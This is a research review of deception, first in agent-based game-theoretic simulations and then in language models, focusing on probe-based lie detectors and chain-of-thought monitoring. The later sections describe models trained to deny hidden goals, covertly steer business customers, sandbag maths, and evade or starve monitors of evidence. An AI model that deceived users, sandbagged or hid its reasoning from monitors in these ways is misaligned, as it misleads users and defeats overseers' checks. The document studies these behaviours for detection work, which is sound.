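Sarkadi and colleagues tested six mixes of strategies under two learning conditions, with 1,000 runs of each combination. Each run had a population of 100 agents and lasted 100,000 games. The learning conditions were "weak/intermediate", with $s$ at 1,000, and "strong", in which an agent always copies the higher earner.

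### What a deceiver pays

The 2019 model of a single deceiver left out cognitive load and leakage, two ideas from Interpersonal Deception Theory. The population model uses them as the two parts of the cost of deception:

$$c_{\text{Dec}} = \underbrace{n\,(1-t)(1-k)}_{\text{cognitive load}} \;+\; \underbrace{n_{\text{Int}}\,(1-k)\,g}_{\text{leakage}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents the deceiver has to convince, including other deceivers, and $n_{\text{Int}}$ is the number of interrogators. The deceiver's communicative skill, $k$, is 0.5, and the penalty for deception, $g$, is 0.8. Trust, $t$, is the share of the population that does not openly defect.

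Take an invented population of 40 cooperators, 20 deceivers, 20 defectors, 10 interrogators and 10 pool-punishers. Trust is 0.8, so the load is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8. Leakage is 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4, which brings the total to 12. A deceiver meets only four of the other 99 agents in a game, so the model multiplies this total by 4/99, and the deceiver pays about 0.48 per game. The study's formulas then give these average earnings:

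| Strategy | Earnings per game |
|---|---|
| Defector | 1.51 |
| Deceiver | 1.30 |
| Cooperator | 0.77 |
| Pool-punisher | 0.13 |
| Interrogator | −0.59 |

Interrogators do worst because they pay for every cooperator and deceiver they might have to investigate, while the tax gives them little. Agents that copy successful strategies will therefore tend to abandon interrogation, even though it benefits everyone else who contributes.

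Sarkadi and colleagues based their definition of trust on truth-default theory, Timothy Levine's account of why people normally believe others until something makes them suspicious. The definition is odd, though, because in their model only open defection lowers trust. A population made up entirely of deceivers therefore has complete trust, and interrogators can catch deceivers without making anyone else more suspicious.

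Sarkadi later examined this kind of trust in *Self-Governing Hybrid Societies and Deception* (2024). He found that agents can restore lasting cooperation only if they allow for possible deception when deciding how far to trust strangers, according to a summary in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026).

### Six mixes of strategies

The table shows the average shares in the 2021 study. All games also included cooperators and loners. "Contributors" means cooperators and every kind of punisher, interrogator and hybrid. The columns for defectors and deceivers give results from the weaker learning condition.

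| Game | Policing available | Defectors | Deceivers | Contributors, weaker learning | Contributors, strong learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peer- and pool-punishers, no deceivers | 0.1% | – | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 2 | Peer- and pool-punishers | 32.4% | 29.5% | 19.3% | 19.5% |
| 3 | Pool-punishers and interrogators | 37.8% | 21.5% | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 4 | Peer-punishers and interrogators | 34.3% | 25.8% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
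| 5 | Pool-hybrids | 34.4% | 25.8% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 6 | Peer-hybrids | 29.5% | 19.9% | 27.8% | 77.0% |

Peer-punishers made up 99.8% of the population without deceivers, but 13.3% once deceivers were available. Adding separate interrogators reduced the number of deceivers but barely changed the number of contributors. However, games 3 and 4, which added interrogators, each removed one kind of punisher, so the study never tested interrogators alongside both kinds.

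Only peer-hybrids restored cooperation, and only under strong learning. Their share reached 74.2%, while defectors fell to 9.6% and deceivers to 6.3%. When learning was weaker, free-riders still outnumbered contributors.

The formulas help explain why game 2 has no lasting winner:

1. In a population of peer-punishers, a single deceiver pays nothing to deceive, because nobody defects and trust is complete. It earns 2.97 per game, compared with 1.97 for each punisher, so others copy it.
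2. Once everyone deceives, nobody contributes. A single defector saves the effort of pretending and earns slightly more than the deceivers.
3. Once everyone defects, a loner does better with its guaranteed 0.3.
4. Among loners, two or more contributors can play a profitable game together, which gives peer-punishers another chance.

The average shares in game 2 may therefore describe a cycle, with no population staying close to them for long.

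### The cooperation that rests on a tiny difference

Sarkadi and colleagues concluded that societies should regulate shared knowledge through decentralised systems, in which members investigate and punish one another. They pointed to the Silk Road, an online drug market whose members publicly checked sellers' records and received rewards for exposing bad sellers. This conclusion depends on game 6, where the two learning conditions gave very different results. Their results were nearly the same in every other game.

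The two conditions give nearly the same results because an $s$ of 1,000 is not weak under the usual copying formula. An agent that sees another earn just 0.01 more copies it with a probability above 99.99%, so the conditions should differ only when strategies earn almost exactly the same.

That happens in game 6. The next table gives the earnings when one newcomer joins 99 peer-hybrids, with the leakage formula applied to peer-hybrids because they also interrogate.

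| Newcomer | Newcomer earns | Each peer-hybrid earns |
|---|---|---|
| Loner | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Defector | 0.17 | 1.94 |
| Deceiver | 1.37 | 1.94 |
| Cooperator | 1.9798 | 1.9800 |

A lone cooperator earns only 0.0002 less than the peer-hybrids, and under strong learning no peer-hybrid copies it. But with $s$ at 1,000, a peer-hybrid that compares itself with the cooperator copies it about 45% of the time. Once there are two cooperators, they earn about 0.02 more than the peer-hybrids, because the peer-hybrids now have two agents to investigate. Cooperation without policing can then spread, and free-riders can exploit it.

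This near tie arises because the tax on cooperators and the cost of interrogating an agent are both set to 0.5. If interrogation cost 0.51, the lone cooperator would earn slightly more than the peer-hybrids, and strong learning would no longer keep it out. Sarkadi and colleagues found that a higher tax favoured peer-hybrids, which fits this explanation. They explained the effect of strong learning differently, saying that agents need to learn quickly to identify and punish deceivers. But strong learning in the simulation means reliably copying the higher earner, however small the difference, and doesn't make agents better at detecting deception.

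The comparison with centralised policing has a similar problem. A pool-hybrid loses its fixed 0.7 even when there is nobody to punish, so cooperators can always do better than it. Sarkadi and colleagues had to raise the penalty for deception from 0.8 to over 800 before it began to help contributors in game 5. This is good evidence against funding central enforcement that way, but weak evidence against central enforcement in general.

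The study also found that deceivers won in games 2 and 6 when their communicative skill was at its maximum. According to the formulas, a single deceiver could enter a population of peer-hybrids once its skill exceeded about 0.68, not far above the 0.5 used in the main runs.

Every run started with 100 defectors, so the results measure how often cooperation emerges in a population that starts with none, not how long an existing cooperative society can survive deceivers. In game 6 under strong learning, the peer-hybrids' share had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Part of the shortfall from 100% may come from runs in which the peer-hybrids had not yet taken over.

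An agent in this study "deceives" by receiving the earnings that the formula assigns to deceivers. Unlike the Jason dealer, it does not reason about anyone. It has no beliefs, sends no messages and cannot choose a different lie for a different hearer. The study can therefore show how rewards and penalties affect the spread of deception, but not whether a particular method of investigation would catch a liar.

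### An arms race in mind-reading

*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (Sarkadi, 2023) added theory of mind to this kind of model. In its Evolutionary Deception Game, deceivers and the agents that investigate them can have different levels of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one level higher than deceivers to dominate them, which produced a cycle in which each side pushed the other to reason more deeply. Population size and the strength of social learning also affected which strategies dominated.

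The race is unequal because investigators must reason at a higher level than deceivers, who only have to match them. If deceivers reason at level one and investigators at level two, a deceiver that reaches level two is no longer dominated, so the investigators need level three.

How far such a race would go depends on how much extra work another level requires and how much it helps. The Werewolf characters needed many more models for each further level, and a third level brought little benefit in de Weerd and colleagues' games. If the extra work outweighs the benefit, agents that copy successful strategies should abandon the extra level, even if it would help them detect deception.

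Investigators may also be able to resist deceivers without modelling another level of reasoning. To do this, Alon, Barnby and colleagues gave a receiver checks for behaviour that fits no type of opponent it knows. Song and colleagues cite the 2023 arms-race study as showing that such defences work only when agents care about their own earnings, and fail when agents want to do better than others. But *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), an earlier version of Alon and colleagues' paper, also reported less exploitation in a zero-sum game. That restriction therefore can't apply to every competitive game, because in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so earning more means beating the opponent.

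### When agents want to come out ahead

The same distinction is central to Sarkadi and Lewis's work on how lies, bullshit and deception evolve in populations. According to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found that deception became evolutionarily stable (other strategies could not displace it) only when agents cared about doing better than others. An agent that wants to come out ahead has a reason to give up 2 units to make a rival lose 3, but one that cares only about its own earnings does not.

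One of their models, Deceiver's Game X, has three strategies. Deceivers try to create false beliefs, with either true or false statements. Truth-tellers are honest and check nothing. Investigators are also honest but check what others say, at a cost. The table gives the payoffs for each meeting, where $e$ is the benefit of exploiting a truth-teller, $d$ the cost of deceiving and $v$ the cost of verification. It uses the model's standard values of 0.5 for $e$ and 0.25 for $v$, with $d$ set to 0.4. In each meeting, one agent loses what the other gains, and agents with the same strategy earn nothing from each other.

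| Meeting | Winner | Gain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver and truth-teller | Deceiver | $e-d$ | 0.10 |
| Investigator and deceiver | Investigator | $d-v$ | 0.15 |
| Truth-teller and investigator | Truth-teller | $v$ | 0.25 |

The truth-teller receives nothing from the investigator. It comes out ahead only because the investigator has paid to check an honest statement.

With these values, the strategies form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which each beats one and loses to the other. This happens when deceiving costs between 0.25 and 0.5. If deceiving costs less than verification, deceivers beat both other strategies. If deceiving costs more than exploiting a truth-teller is worth, truth-tellers beat both. So even agents that try to beat their rivals do not always settle on deception.

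In a fully mixed population, the three strategies have equal payoffs when 50% of agents deceive, 30% tell the truth and 20% investigate. This balance follows from the payoff values, and an actual run may circle around it without settling.

Song and colleagues also studied an added penalty for exposed deceivers and found that it moved the cycle towards deceivers and investigators rather than stabilising truth-telling. This happens because their formula multiplies the result of a meeting between a deceiver and an investigator by one minus the penalty. When $d$ is 0.4, a penalty of 0.8 cuts the deceiver's loss from 0.15 to 0.03, and the balance point moves to about 66% deceivers, 8% truth-tellers and 26% investigators. Since the penalty as modelled protects deceivers, the result is weak evidence of what a real fine would do.

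### Truth-tellers who help deceivers

Song and colleagues then asked what happens when some agents never change strategy. They placed 900 agents on networks and fixed a share of them as truth-tellers or investigators. The other agents kept copying more successful neighbours. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds of updating, and the researchers averaged the results from the last 5,000 rounds over 20 runs.

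Committed truth-tellers usually increased deception among the other agents, while committed investigators increased truth-telling. The table shows the strongest effect reported for each network. For the scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections, the table gives the peak effect at low numbers of committed agents.

| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Deceivers | Committed investigators | Truth-tellers |
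|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid, four neighbours each | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Everyone connected | 30% | About 70% | 20% | About 80% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |

Adding committed truth-tellers backfires because they keep telling the truth however often deceivers exploit them, so deceivers always have someone to exploit. Committed investigators make deception less rewarding, and truth-tellers benefit without having to verify anything themselves. In a rock-paper-scissors contest, adding fixed players of one strategy tends to help the strategy that beats it.

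Song and colleagues conclude that adding more committed agents eventually weakens their effect. For the fully connected network, this is probably a result of how they measured the shares. Given the payoffs, all the remaining agents should deceive once committed truth-tellers exceed 30% of the population, and all should tell the truth once committed investigators exceed 20%. The reported shares peak at exactly these thresholds, at 70% and 80%, which are also the remaining agents' shares of the whole population. The paper describes its figures as shares of the uncommitted agents, but if these two are shares of the whole population, they fall beyond the peak because fewer uncommitted agents remain.

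This cannot explain the sharp early peak in scale-free networks. There, 1% is only nine committed agents, and the result may depend heavily on whether one of them happens to have many connections. Agents add up their earnings from all their neighbours, so a well-connected agent can earn far more than others and attract many imitators.

The study interprets the committed agents as AI systems deployed against deception, but in the model they differ from other agents only in never changing strategy. Investigation is also always reliable, an advantage that real fact-checkers do not have. These simplifications limit the practical lesson, but caution about merely adding honest speakers is still justified, because if nobody checks claims, more people who neither check nor retaliate can make deception more profitable.

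### How deceivers and cooperators coexist

Biologists had already modelled deception as a response to cooperation. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, started with conditional cooperators, who help those that cooperate and try not to help defectors. Defectors in the model are either honest and do not hide, or tactical deceivers that give up some of their payoff to avoid being recognised.

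In one example, receiving help adds 1.5 to an agent's payoff and giving help subtracts 0.5. Cooperators mistakenly help an honest defector in 20% of meetings. If deception fools them in 80% of the other meetings, they help a deceiver in 84% of all meetings, which gives the deceiver an average of 1.26. A cooperator among cooperators gets 1, so deceivers spread if deception subtracts less than 0.26 from their payoff. Cooperation collapses as deceivers replace the cooperators. Honest defectors then replace the deceivers, because with nobody left to deceive, deception only lowers an agent's payoff.

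Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if cooperators get better at detection as deception becomes common. If the chance of fooling a cooperator equals the share of the population that does not deceive, and deceiving lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. In the 2021 study, a deceiver's leakage depended on the number of interrogators, but interrogators did not improve as they met more deceivers.

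McNally and Jackson also compared 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 by how many of three cooperative behaviours it showed: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Species with higher scores had more recorded cases of deception, even after the researchers controlled for brain measurements and how much each species had been studied ($p=0.010$ for free-ranging animals). McNally and Jackson stress that these records were mostly anecdotes. The pattern fits their model, but it can't establish that cooperation caused the deception.

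Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, put similar strategies on a square grid, where each agent plays only with its four nearest neighbours. Cooperators recognise open defectors with some probability but never recognise deceivers, who incur a cost to hide. When cooperators recognised every open defector, raising the cost of hiding at first made deceivers more common.

Raising the cost of deception can increase deception because cooperators displace open defectors, defectors displace deceivers, and deceivers displace cooperators. A higher cost slows the deceivers' spread among cooperators, who can then more easily drive out the open defectors, the deceivers' main rivals. Once the defectors are gone, a higher cost reduces deception, and in a moderate version of the game the deceivers disappear when the cost exceeds about 0.4. A small fine for deception could therefore have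 the opposite effect from a large one. The result depends on deceivers having open defectors as rivals and on cooperators never detecting the deceivers, so it does not apply to every kind of deception.

### Populations that play for different stakes

Other models separate the sender of a message from the receiver. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) compared lies by whom they benefit. When a lie harmed both sides, senders soon learned to tell the truth and receivers to believe them. When a lie helped either side at the other's expense, most senders lied and most receivers disbelieved them. When a lie helped both, any mixture of lying and belief could emerge, depending on the payoffs.

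*When Less is More* (2025) found that the side with more at stake, meaning a larger difference between success and failure, was more likely to lose in the long run. It evolved faster and settled on a fixed strategy, which the slower side could then exploit. A receiver that has a lot to lose from being deceived may therefore lose to a sender with less at stake.

Lies can also change who interacts with whom. In an agent-based model from *Effects of deception in social networks* (Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues, 2014), lies told for personal gain caused a social network to break into increasingly separate parts. In the public goods game, by contrast, agents keep meeting at random however much deception there is.

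*A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021) comes closer to the planners that choose a particular lie. Its agents keep variables representing other agents' minds and try to tell lies large enough to serve their purpose but small enough to escape notice. The best size depends on how well the receiver detects lies. Mouth of Truth, the 2003 simulator, has a similar conflict between impact and plausibility. The reputation game's designers expected lying and detection to evolve together, but they built the first steps themselves, starting with basic detection methods, then adding lies adapted to those methods, and then a smarter detection method.

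A more recent simulation used language models as its agents, so no programmer had to list the possible lies. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what each agent said it would do next turn with what it did. The two differed in 44% of declarations when the agents had no permission to lie, and in 65% when they had permission. Most of the increase came from agents announcing one target and attacking another, a behaviour that rose from 17% to 34%.

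An observer who compares an agent's words with its later actions can't tell whether the agent made a false promise or changed its mind between turns, so calling every mismatch a lie is risky. In the payoff models the modeller decides which agents are deceivers, whereas here the observer has to infer intent from behaviour.

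## What these designs assume and what trained neural networks have instead

An observer could see that the language-model agents often announced one thing and did another, but not why. A programmed deceiver leaves better evidence of its reasons because its programmer supplies five things that a trained neural agent either lacks or has in another form.

| What the programmer supplies | What a trained neural agent has in its place |
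|---|---|
| A belief base that a person can read | Activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text |
| A stated goal that the hearer believe something | Tendencies learned in training, and sometimes written reasoning |
| A correct model of the hearer's inferences | Whatever ability to predict people it picked up in training |
| A fixed set of answers | Any text it can write |
| Messages with declared meanings | Ordinary sentences without labels |

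Anyone can check for deception by inspecting the data items on the left. In the car dealer's case, an inspector would find the belief that the BMW is not safe, the goal of making the buyer think it is worth buying, the stored inference from safety to a purchase, and an outgoing message that the BMW is safe. If the dealer had made an honest mistake, the belief base would agree with the message.

### Looking for beliefs in activations

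No programmer decides what a network's activations mean, so there is no line to look up. Researchers instead collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A linear probe computes

$$P(\text{dishonest}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from the training examples.

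Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes in 2025 on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), these probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from their training data. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen dishonest answer above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

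A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful detector, because the user must also choose a threshold for raising an alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents under pressure, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. Suppose 10 in 1,000 statements are lies, and a detector catches 57% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest statements. It will catch about 6 lies and flag about 20 honest statements, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be correct.

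Small errors in setting the threshold can also change the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

*AgentDecept* also shows that a probe can detect dishonesty without access to the deceiver's beliefs. The deceptive agents ran on Gemini, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what those agents had done. The probe may help an auditor, but it measures how one model represents another's behaviour, which is more like a reader's suspicion that an agent is lying than an entry in that agent's belief base.

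### Finding out what a network believes

To test a probe, researchers need answers they know to be lies, so they need to know what the model believes. They can read a Jason agent's beliefs directly from its belief base. But Cooney and colleagues point out that establishing what a neural network believes is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test probes only on models whose lies show up in at least some setting.

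A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and for most families they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

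They then trained 13 models of their own. One of them treats its user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes *allée*, the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny this, then answers that it has no information.

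The researchers kept only the lies where the written reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also tested some of the models on tasks unlike the training examples. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. A belief that affects French grammar as well as answers to direct questions resembles an entry in a belief base, which many plans can use.

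Detectors that worked on models told to lie did much worse on these models, which were trained to lie. The table gives the detectors' median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies they caught and the share of honest answers they recognized as honest. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | What it uses | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe, after Goldowsky-Dill | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
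| Follow-up probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The answer probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set using ordinary conversations no longer separated the two.

### The same denial, true and false

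A few months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results on seven of the same trained models. They count a model as believing a statement if any of these conditions holds:

- The conversation so far contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a search result that states it.
- The model reliably asserts the statement once the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to deny it.
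- The model could not have done well on its training data without absorbing the statement.

The condition about evidence in the conversation is the weakest, since a model can overlook evidence. But researchers can use it to label a transcript without testing each model separately. Hollinsworth and colleagues used it to label most of their 163,016 training transcripts, then trained larger probes, some of which combine activations from many words and several layers of the network. They test an answer by adding the question "Did you respond truthfully?", inserting "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and comparing the probe's two scores.

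In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them was telling the truth. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so nobody could have told the true denial from the false one by reading the text. A probe on the models' activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. This is the best evidence so far that activations can reveal something about a model's beliefs that its words do not.

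Across eight models with hidden goals, the same type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. The researchers kept only the lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's written reasoning, so the test would have excluded a model that never mentioned its goal while reasoning. They also compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and to denying that it had lied, which worked as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913. For these models, much of the information was therefore available from the output probabilities, without searching the activations.

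The lowest score, 0.63, came from a model trained to do badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has such a goal until the subject comes up, and the score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but such results are hard to interpret. When a probe's output differs from the label, either could be wrong, and a trained network has no belief base that researchers can check.

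Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors help auditors alongside other tools, even if they respond to something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that detectors support claims such as "we are 95% sure this model does not believe it has a certain goal." The later results make the weak hope more credible. The strong hope requires a detector that works on beliefs nobody has confirmed by other means, and no test so far has included such beliefs.

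### One network, several speakers

A Jason agent has a single belief base, but a language model can answer as many different characters. One model trained by Hollinsworth and colleagues steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but behaves normally with customers on the free tier. A probe with a 2% false-alarm rate flagged 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free customers. The researchers suggest that the character serving free customers "believes" it has no hidden goal. The same weights produce both characters, so it isn't clear which character's belief the denial should match.

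von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle this by definition. A model's *default belief* is what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie, and any answer that contradicts it counts as a lie, even in character. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested whether earlier probes would still flag the falsehoods.

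Most of the probes seemed to pass, but they could have done so just by detecting the instruction to play a character, because the true answers all came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the characters. The researchers therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction. They also tested whether the probes detect obedience rather than truth. In this test, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, as more truthful than "[11]", which follows the format but is wrong. The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

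| Probe | Character against assistant | Same instruction for both | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probe, after Goldowsky-Dill | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up probe, after Cooney | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on paired true and false answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on examples in which a correct answer broke an instruction, so its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising. Its score on the role-play test is better evidence. They think that confusing truth with obedience at least partly explains why other probes failed there. The probe trained on paired answers suggests that there is more to it. It did worst on obedience but held up well on role-play, even though the false answers were the obedient ones there too.

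Reversing the output of a probe with an AUROC of 0.33 would raise its score to 0.67, so the activations still contain information that separates true answers from false ones. A score far below 0.5 therefore does not show that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it, which supports the title of *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

### Predicting what a hearer will think

The programmed dealer starts with a correct list of the buyer's inferences. A language model has no such list, but it may have learned from human writing to predict what people will conclude. Researchers have tested this with false-belief tasks from child psychology. In a typical task, one person puts an object somewhere and leaves, another person moves it, and the child or model has to work out where the first person thinks it is.

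According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 answered 93% of such tasks correctly, about as well as a nine-year-old. For another of his tests, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks that the model could not have memorised. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as a six-year-old on these. GPT-4 is the more advanced model but matched younger children, so these comparisons probably depend heavily on the test.

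Tomer Ullman found that small changes to such tasks could make a language model fail. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-3.5 passed many original tasks of this kind but failed to recognise that the change had removed the false belief. A dealer with this weakness would expect a lie about a cracked frame to work on a buyer who was looking at the crack.

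These models are several generations old, so their errors are weak evidence about current models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* also reports lower accuracy on second-order tasks, where a model must infer what one person thinks another believes. It warns that structured tests may make a model's social reasoning look more robust than it is.

These tasks test whether a language model can report someone's belief when asked. Even a perfect score would not show that it uses a hearer's beliefs to decide what to say, as the dealer does with the buyer. Researchers could test this by changing what the hearer knows and seeing whether the language model chooses a different lie.

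### Free text in place of labelled answers

The programmed dealer has few enough possible answers to test them all, but a language model can write almost anything, so it has many ways to mislead without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of deception and look only for statements that the model believes are false, so even a probe that worked perfectly by their standard would not flag the estate agent's remark about the shining floor.

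*AgentDecept* also trains probes for concealment (leaving out important information) and equivocation (being deliberately unclear). Its detector for all three kinds of deception caught 35.9% of cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, compared with 56.8% for a detector of false statements alone. Most of the deceptive examples were false statements, so these figures are weak evidence of how well probes detect concealment or equivocation.

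Free text also lacks a label such as `tell`, which marks a message as an assertion. When a model playing a flat-earther writes that the Earth is flat, researchers have to decide whether it is lying. von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because a user sees the same false information whatever the model's reason for writing it. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model may sincerely adopt a character's beliefs and so not be lying by their definition. One could also treat the answer as a performance that, like an actor's line, asserts nothing. A probe's published accuracy depends partly on which view the researchers took.

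### Written reasoning as a record of intentions

Probes for false statements do not show why a model made them. In a BDI agent, the goal and the intention give the reason. The nearest equivalent in many language models is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When the model with the secret about gender writes in its chain of thought that it should deny what it knows, the sentence reads much like a stored intention to deceive.

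A judge model that read this reasoning detected lies by Cooney and colleagues' trained models with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, far better than any other detector. But the comparison favours the judge because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. They also trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so the reasoning might not reflect how the models arrive at their answers.

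More recent models may put less of their reasoning into words. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Astra performs a task, then a monitoring model reads the task and Astra's reasoning and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer.

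The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes this mainly to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often leaves out the evidence the monitor needs. In several tests, the difference largely disappeared when Astra wrote more. It remained on one set of health questions, where a planted change affected Astra's answers but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers to these questions still mentioned the planted information more often than Sol's did.

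OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, but cautions that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests with such instructions. It saw no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text, and found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. These findings are reasons not to read the decline as a sign of bad intent, but they do not make the reasoning a better record. Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative even when nobody had told it to evade monitors.

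Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared this would set a precedent that other companies would extend until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. They were not necessarily claiming that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, which is worrying, but OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture did not cause this change.

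A BDI agent needs a stored intention in order to act, so if someone deletes the intention, the agent stops carrying out the plan. No chain of thought can fully match this advantage. Models sometimes need written reasoning in the same way, especially for long problems, but OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models with its reasoning switched off. For those tasks, an empty chain of thought would not show that Astra had no plan.

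### Whether networks have beliefs and intentions

Some researchers think that words such as "believes" and "intends" do not belong in descriptions of neural networks. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) cite Murray Shanahan's warning that such words encourage people to treat AI systems as human. Sarkadi makes a related distinction between "clueless" language models, which produce sentences without understanding their meaning in context, and machines that reason about how their words will change other minds and have a motive to deceive.

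A BDI agent's belief stays in place until something changes it, is available to every plan, and combines with goals to produce actions. A language model may deny a goal to one customer and pursue it with another, or produce a false sentence as a learned reflex. Several probes that appeared to measure models' beliefs turned out to respond to obedience instead. This can strengthen the view that no single state in a model does what a belief does. If that view is right, saying that the model lied may suggest more organisation than the model has.

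But the standard for saying that a trained network has a belief must not be higher than the one for Jason. A Jason belief is only an entry in a list, and it counts as a belief because of how the program uses it. If that is enough, a pattern of activations that the network uses in the same way should count too, even though nobody wrote it.

On another view, a system has beliefs and intentions whenever attributing them predicts what it will do, whether or not a probe can find them. Assuming that the model with the secret believes its user is a woman predicts the feminine verb, and assuming that it also wants to keep this secret predicts the denial. No simpler description covers both as well. But assuming a reflex often predicts the same answers as assuming a belief, so the test has to include situations unlike those in training, such as the translation task.

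A view between these positions is that networks have internal states that partly play the roles of belief and intention. It fits the experiments best, at least for belief, because it explains how a probe could distinguish a true denial from an identical false one, and why the result changed with the character the model was playing. The word "partly" matters because a belief that exists only for business customers is much less useful to an inspector than an entry that always sits in the same list. There is less evidence for internal states that act as intentions, since Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect deceptive intent.

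Ordinary speakers seem less troubled by these questions. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Markus Kneer (2021) tested experimentally how people apply the concept of lying to robots. Participants were willing to say that a robot intended to deceive, called its lies "lies" as readily as a human's, and blamed it to the same extent. This agrees with the later survey of moral judgments by Sarkadi, Mei and Awad. Kneer's result is good evidence that the everyday concept of lying does not require a human speaker. But people also say that a car refuses to start, so the result is weak evidence about robots' internal states.

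### Belief and intention defined by behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) keeps the concepts without requiring any particular data structure. It defines an agent as believing a statement if the agent acts as though it knows the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it known the statement was false.

The later paper defines intention by the agent's reasons for acting. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it if that action were also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if he were going to be paid anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the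 fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

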